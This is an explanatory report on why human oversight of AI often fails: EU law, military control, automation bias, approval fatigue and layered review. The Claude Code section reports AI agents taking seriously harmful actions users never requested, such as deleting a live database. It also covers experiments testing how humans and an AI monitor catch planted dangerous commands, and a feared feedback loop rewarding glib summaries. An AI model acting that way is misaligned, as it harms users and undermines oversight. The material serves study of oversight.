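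The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the system's automatic logs, make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

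The duty to monitor and suspend would be the biggest change for the benefits office, where nobody is responsible for noticing patterns across cases. Article 26 legally requires the office to spot such patterns, at least as far as the provider's instructions describe what to monitor. An office that left the model running after thirty reports of misread payslips would have to justify that decision.

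It is less clear whether "necessary support" includes enough time for each case. The phrase can naturally be read that way, since competence and authority are of little use to someone with two minutes per file. But the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, and an office could cite this to defend its staffing. An organisational chart can show who has authority, but not whether they have training or support. Yet according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that have to document their oversight tend to point to a chart and assume it is enough.

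### Dates, guidelines and missing standards

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus", postponed them shortly beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI, and now they must support it. The separate requirement to assign oversight to trained people remains.

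The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before these dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office bought its model in 2026 and never changed the design significantly, its claimants might not get the protection of Articles 14 and 26 until that date. Article 22 of the GDPR protects them in the meantime.

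Organisations preparing for the new dates have little official detail to work from. A company that follows a harmonised standard, an officially recognised technical specification, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. So no harmonised standard yet defines effective human oversight.

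The European Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The Commission released a draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover which systems count as high-risk. Separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Articles 14 and 26, are to follow. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

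Under the GDPR, adding a human can take a decision out of Article 22. But under the draft, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely because a human oversees it, since oversight doesn't change what the system is for or where organisations will use it. If the final version keeps this position, a nominal reviewer will provide less legal protection than under data protection law.

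### Human control of armed force

In military debates, the equivalent of what data protection lawyers call meaningful involvement is "meaningful human control". In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" was needed because a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They called for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target's surroundings and the weapon's effects, time for human judgement and intervention, and somebody who is accountable.

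The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials explained at UN talks in 2018 that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander might exercise such judgement by deciding to switch on a ship's missile defences in a particular area for the next hour, without anyone approving each shot.

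Critics regard the flexibility of the word "appropriate" as a weakness because a military can decide for itself that very little judgement is appropriate. The case for flexibility is that approving every shot may be impossible against incoming missiles, and requiring approval might only produce a formality. Besides relying on operators' judgement, the directive required realistic testing and training, and senior officials had to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These safeguards apply earlier, when there is time to think, but they offer less protection if the battlefield later differs from the one the officials had in mind.

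A person can also approve every target and still add little, if the testimony about Israel's Lavender system is accurate. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published a report by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as an AI system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage marked up to 37,000 as suspects. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred of the people marked, found the system about 90 per cent accurate and then approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check in that time was that the target was a man.

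If this account is right, the review could stop hardly any of the errors that mattered. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 100 of every 1,000 marks would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. More care in those 20 seconds would not have helped much, because the check did not use the information that distinguishes a militant from a civilian.

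The Israeli army disputes the account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the records of individual strikes. But the accounts differ partly because the army described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did under pressure. The army could require an independent examination of each target even if, in practice, the examination took 20 seconds. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one would help settle the dispute.

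Agreements between states are vaguer still. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account included a more general commitment that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower commitment, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written summary. Even in writing, a requirement that humans be involved in military decisions would not have settled much, because a 20-second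 check also involves a human.

### The case against mandates, and for keeping them

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green objects that experiments show people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. This makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, and for the agency and its supplier to avoid blame when the algorithm does harm.

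The benefits office illustrates the second objection. Suppose a critic complains that 50 wrong recommendations a day are too many for decisions about people's rent and food. The head of the office can reply that a caseworker checks every one, as the law requires. If the caseworkers stop 15 errors, 35 still take effect, but the reply makes the complaint much less persuasive. Without the caseworkers, the office would have had to defend the model's own error rate, and perhaps could not.

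Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. For the benefits office, the evidence might come from a trial in which caseworkers handle old claims with known answers, at their normal pace and with the model's recommendations on screen. If they missed most of the model's errors, the office could not list their approval as a safeguard.

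Placing the burden of proof only on algorithms can keep a worse process in use. Caseworkers without a model also make mistakes, and few agencies have ever had to prove how many. If the old process wrongly decides 80 claims a day and the new one would wrongly decide 35, each day of delay in approval leaves 45 more people with the wrong result. The agency's evidence should therefore compare the proposed arrangement with the one it would replace. Democratic review is also less suited to a bank or a small employer than to a welfare agency.

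There are also good reasons to keep the mandates. Corrêa's *Better together* identifies several claims in the literature about how oversight supports fairness, including that it can reduce bias and error and that it creates accountability by assigning the task to particular people. Green's evidence is mainly about error. A named overseer with real authority can be worth having even if she misses many mistakes, because a claimant has someone to address and the organisation has someone who must answer. If she lacks that authority, naming her only creates the scapegoat that Green warns about.

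The Uber case is perhaps the best argument for a mandate. The drivers won because Article 22 existed and because the court would not take the company's word for what its reviewers did. If Europe had dropped the requirement because human review is often symbolic, the drivers could not have argued in court that the review in their case was symbolic. A mandate therefore helps people harmed by a decision when courts demand evidence that the company has met it. If courts accept a signature as proof, the mandate has the effect Green fears.

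EU law will soon require an assessment that could include some of the proof Green asks for. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and certain other deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and to describe how they will implement human oversight. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and will take comments until 15 January 2027. But a description is much less than the evidence Green wants. The benefits office could truthfully write that five caseworkers and a supervisor approve every payment, without mentioning that nobody has tested whether they notice a misread payslip.

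## Why do people approve AI outputs they have not checked?

All five caseworkers in the benefits office could be conscientious and still approve most recommendations without checking them. The simplest reason is that they don't have enough time.

### Too little time

Suppose five caseworkers each have six hours a day for reviews after meetings, phone calls and paperwork. Together they have 30 hours for 1,000 recommendations, or 108 seconds per recommendation. A proper check takes eight minutes, in which a caseworker opens the file, reads the payslips and compares them with the claim. At that pace they can check 225 cases and must approve the other 775 without checking them.

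If they pick the 225 at random, those cases will contain about 11 of the day's 50 errors, so the office would catch at most 22.5 per cent of errors on average. The caseworkers could instead spend 108 seconds on every case, but they would catch only mistakes that show up that quickly, such as a claim filed under the wrong name. Checking every case properly would take 133 hours a day, which would require 23 caseworkers instead of five.

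*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general condition for reviewing every output that needs it as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of those outputs in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the benefits office, V × L is 133 hours and C is 30 hours. Naito is mainly concerned with places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets outsiders submit far more material than before. If the load there grows by 30 per cent a year, it doubles in 2.6 years, which cancels out the effect of doubling the number of reviewers. The growth rate is an assumption, but the calculation shows why hiring may not keep up.

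When time runs short, reviewers tend to become more lenient. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Research that Naito cites found that they then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. One likely reason is that examiners have to find grounds to reject an application but can approve it if they find none.

### Automation bias

More time would not solve the whole problem, because automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs even when the evidence against them is on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

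Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as an AI's was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. There was no real AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to one.

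The EDPS suggests that operators defer to a system's apparent expertise, especially when it processes complex data and they feel unqualified to challenge it. A caseworker might assume that a model trained on thousands of claims has detected something she missed.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, which the instructions said had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the AI's advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that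 and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' fell too, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of the errors, not much better than the 50 per cent they would have caught by guessing between two possible answers. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 per cent said so.

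Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues had expected this to protect them from automation bias. But in the last block, this group got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The group's initial answers were still about as accurate as at the beginning, so on balance they were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

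Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led participants to question themselves rather than the system.

The trial was artificial. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and real systems seldom fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block. With only 24 people in each group, the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that judging first may not be enough on its own.

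### Rare errors

Deferring to an AI is often sensible. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI's advice was right 90 per cent of the time, while the participants who received it were right 81 per cent of the time. They would have done better by accepting all of it. But the habit of deferring left them poorly prepared for cases where the advice was wrong.

People also have little reason to keep checking a system that is usually right. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a caseworker who spends eight minutes properly checking each case will find an average of one error every two hours and 40 minutes. If the model improved to five errors in 1,000, she would find one about every 27 hours. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them.

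The underlying problem, as Naito summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, is that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least: watching a system that usually works, and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

Less vigilance doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If the caseworkers stop 15 of 50 errors, 35 wrong decisions take effect, compared with only five if the improved model makes five errors and they stop none. But the office then depends on the model staying that good. If an update raised the number of errors to 80 a day, caseworkers who had seen almost only correct recommendations for months would probably be slow to notice.

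### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another may stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Developers may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

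The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, in which a second AI model screens each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check had let through. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

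This fall fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may have cared little about what happened to a test environment. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly may be over-represented among those who had already seen 50 prompts.

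Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the 89 per cent is hard to judge. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The missing rate doesn't affect the low human result, but testers might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk.

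Usage data from Claude Code partly answers this objection. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without checking. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about, and it comes up less often than a request to run a single command. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. It does show that the same kind of user will stop and disagree when the question seems worth answering.

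According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks switched off.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check, as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

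Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approval could also affect later versions of an AI system, because developers often use people's reactions for training and evaluation. If tired users approve whatever comes with a smooth, confident summary, training may reward such summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound. The next version's outputs would then be even easier to approve without checking. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

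### The cost of saying no

A reviewer may notice an error and still let it through because objecting is harder than agreeing, as it was for the Polish advisers, who had to justify only their changes. If rejecting a recommendation in the benefits office meant filling in a ten-minute form, each rejection would take as long as reviewing five or six other cases.

Reviewers also bear more of the blame for wrongly rejecting an output than for wrongly approving one. A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation shares the blame with the model and the supervisor who countersigned it, but if she rejects a correct one, the blame is hers alone. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

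Doctors may have good reason for this fear. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered malpractice suits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the condition.

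The AI was right in both cases, but the radiologist could not have known that at the time. Her safest course is therefore to act on every AI alarm, because a false alarm usually leads to another scan, while a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary follow-up tests. The pressure to agree with the AI applies mainly when it raises an alarm, since a radiologist who sees a tumour that the AI has missed has no such reason to keep quiet.

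Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI made errors. This suggests that part of the penalty comes from jurors believing the AI is rarely wrong. Real courts have issued few rulings on the question so far. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

### Loss of skill

Even a careful reviewer can catch only the errors she knows how to recognise. Mitchell and colleagues draw a second point from Bainbridge, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer": the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills and understanding of the situation that they would need to intervene.

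The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors had been using an AI that helps find growths that can turn into cancer. When they worked without it, their detection rate was about 20 per cent lower than before the tool arrived, according to Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025). ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) reports the drop as six percentage points.

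The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* mentions that the doctors were performing more procedures and may have been tired. They may also have become less attentive without losing any skill. Either way, they were worse at the unaided judgement needed to catch the AI's mistakes.

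Not everyone in medicine is worried about losing skills. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. His example shows that people can safely lose a skill once better technology makes it unnecessary. It is less reassuring for AI oversight, because reviewers who are relied on to catch the AI's errors still need the skill.

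Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Their argument is plausible, but some of their evidence for mental decline comes from users' own accounts and early brain-activity research, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

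### Reviewers who do push back

People do not always accept what an AI recommends. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did.

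A third of the professionals had no AI, and another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a discriminatory AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants what kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. When deciding on their own, they had somewhat favoured women. The discriminatory AI led them to favour men instead, while with the fair AI the gender gap disappeared. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

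Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An auditor who saw only how often the professionals rejected the AI's advice might have thought them vigilant, but rejecting it did not stop the discrimination.

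In follow-up interviews, 13 participants helped explain why. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they got too little feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI may never learn which of her objections were right.

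Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at telling good advice from bad. They decide which hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. It flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A technical fault then made the tool show some wrong scores, and nobody discovered the fault until later.

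In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff decisions had matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than displayed, against about 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this band whose displayed score had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the rest.

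Staff were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those flagged wrongly. The difference is modest, though some of the wrongly flagged families may still have needed a visit. Staff still regularly overrode the flag, even though this required extra approval, while the Polish advisers hardly ever overrode their algorithm.

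The doctors in the heart-sound trial also had professional training, and they could replay each recording as often as they liked, so lack of time doesn't explain their poorer results. But they had little besides the recording to check the AI against. The Allegheny screeners could check a doubtful score against the caller's account and the county's own records of the family's history, which still contained the correct information that the tool had failed to read. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this access as a key reason for the Allegheny result.

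Allegheny County also didn't expect staff to follow the score every time, because the tool measured only some of what mattered. The Polish advisers had less freedom than the county's staff and very little time. The caseworkers in the benefits office have payslips on file, much as the Allegheny staff had records, but they can hardly use them in 108 seconds.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions and could not vary these conditions one at a time, so they can't say which mattered most. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly off. The researchers also raise the possibility that staff did well because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Nobody yet knew whether recruits who had never worked without a score would do the same.

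## Do several layers of checking catch more errors than one?

A second check usually catches some errors the first missed, but often far fewer than a simple calculation predicts. In the benefits office, the value of the supervisor's countersignature depends mostly on whether she can see mistakes the caseworkers can't.

### The case for a second check

Suppose one reviewer misses a share m1 of errors and another misses a share m2. If their misses are independent, meaning that the errors the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second to catch than any others, the share of errors that both miss is m1 × m2.

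Suppose the caseworkers and the supervisor would each catch 40 per cent of the day's 50 errors if they worked alone. Each misses 60 per cent, so together they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, and catch 64 per cent. The caseworkers alone would stop 20 errors, and the supervisor would raise the total to 32.

Engineers rely on the same arithmetic. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that two independent parts both fail is 1 in 100 million. Manufacturers can therefore demonstrate by calculation a level of reliability that they could never show in a laboratory. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, expects a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail at most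 once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, although it could have flown on one. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer was identical and shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Both were common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

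### Errors that both reviewers miss

In the benefits office, the shared weakness might be the screen. Suppose it shows the model's summary of a claimant's income but not the payslips, so 25 of the 50 errors can't be seen. The caseworkers and the supervisor each catch 80 per cent of the other 25, which is 20 errors, or 40 per cent of the total. Testing them separately would therefore give the same results as before.

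Together, however, they miss 4 per cent of the visible errors (one of 25) and all 25 of the invisible ones. They catch 24 of the 50 errors, or 48 per cent instead of 64. The caseworkers catch 20 of these, and the supervisor catches four more instead of 12.

In general, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is m1 × m2 plus the covariance of their chances of missing each error. The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch tend to be hard for the other. In this example it is 0.16, which raises the share both miss from 0.36 to 0.52.

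The covariance can also be negative, and then two checks catch more errors than they would if they were independent. Suppose the supervisor worked from the payslips instead of the screen, and caught 80 per cent of the errors that the caseworkers can't see but none of the others. Her own catch rate would still be 40 per cent, but together she and the caseworkers would stop 40 of the 50 errors.

Engineers call this approach functional diversity. Some aircraft, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. In a related approach, design diversity, separate teams build the same component in different ways. According to Downer, experiments suggest that design diversity is safer than using identical copies but not as safe as true independence would be. He suggests it falls short partly because designers with similar professional backgrounds, working from similar specifications,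 tend to arrive at similar designs.

The same applies when one AI system reviews another's work. A second copy of the benefits model would probably misread the payslips of people with two jobs just as the first did. Another company's model might read them correctly, but only if the office gave it the payslips and not just the first model's summary.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands in Claude Code, the commands that got past the AI reviewer seem to have been harder than average for people too. The human testers stopped 13.6 per cent of all the commands, but only six of the 116 that the AI reviewer let through, or about 5 per cent. If the two sets of misses were independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. An organisation could test two AI systems in the same way, by comparing the share of errors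 that both miss with m1 × m2.

### Less effort when others share the task

Another difference between people and engine parts is that people know they have a backup. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when others share the same task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether social loafing cancels the benefit of a second person. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did control-room work in a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw data. Half believed they were solely responsible for this task. The others believed they shared it with a partner at the next workstation and that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance.

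People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked 85. Teams averaged 125 diagnoses checked by at least one partner, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as the people who were alone, they would have covered about 137 between them. Loafing eliminated roughly half the expected gain. The study had too few participants to tell whether the remaining advantage of 13 diagnoses was real or due to chance.

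The gap also widened over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation and sense of liability, so asking reviewers whether they are trying hard may not reveal that they are checking less.

The automated system in that experiment never failed, so the results cover checking but not error detection. Cymek measured detection in a later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When team members expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals.

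Suppose each reviewer in the benefits office makes a quarter less effort because the work is shared, and so catches 60 per cent of the visible errors instead of 80. Then 16 per cent of those 25 errors, or four, get past both reviewers. They catch the other 21, which is 42 per cent of all the errors and only one more than the caseworkers would have caught alone at full effort.

The second check also creates mistakes. If the caseworkers wrongly reject 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, and the supervisor wrongly rejects 2 per cent of those that reach her, she adds about 19 wrongful rejections a day while stopping one more error.

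### Sagan's critique of redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons. The first is common-cause failure, since each new guard might be the insider who lets the attackers in. The second is loafing, which Sagan calls shirking. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected, as when drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts.

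To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. He instead reduced each guard's effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level for each guard added. The table shows how often at least one guard would succeed if their failures were otherwise independent.

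| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15 per cent each | Bunn: minus 5 per cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. The assumptions give different results for the fifth and sixth guards, and Bunn says that nobody knew which curve was right. He recommended testing this with mock break-ins. Sagan's collapse to zero is hard to believe, since many sites employ far more than six guards, but even under Bunn's milder version of the 15 per cent loss, guards beyond the third add almost no benefit.

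Overcompensation could easily wipe out a small gain. When both reviewers make less effort, 29 of the benefits office's 50 errors get through, compared with 30 if the caseworkers worked alone. If the head of the office trusted the countersignature enough to give the model slightly harder claims, and its errors rose from 50 to 52, about 30 would get through, the same as with the caseworkers alone.

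Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms for a guard force that keeps growing until people feel safe. As the force grew, security rose and then fell because insiders infiltrated it, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the site more exposed to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but its numbers come from assumptions rather than data on real guards.

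A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that dedicated workers get around checks that stop them doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are hard to remember. In the benefits office, a supervisor with a backlog might lend her login to a caseworker so that claimants get their money by Friday. The record would then show two approvals, although one person gave both.

That would also defeat the two-person principle, which prevents anyone from taking a critical action alone. Bunn notes that nuclear forces routinely apply it when handling weapons, and that Russia's weapons guards work in threes. Its main purpose is to stop a traitor, who would need an accomplice. Bunn argues that more guards don't necessarily mean more insider risk, partly because a larger force makes the rule easier to apply. In the benefits office, the rule could stop a caseworker from approving a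 false claim by her cousin if the supervisor looks closely enough to refuse, but it wouldn't catch an honest mistake that neither of them can see.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Layers can also do harm by giving conflicting orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a warning system that tracks nearby planes. When two planes are at risk of colliding, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

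The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the two planes collided. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders, repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

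Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. The FAA concludes that the planes would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet at impact, so it would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below.

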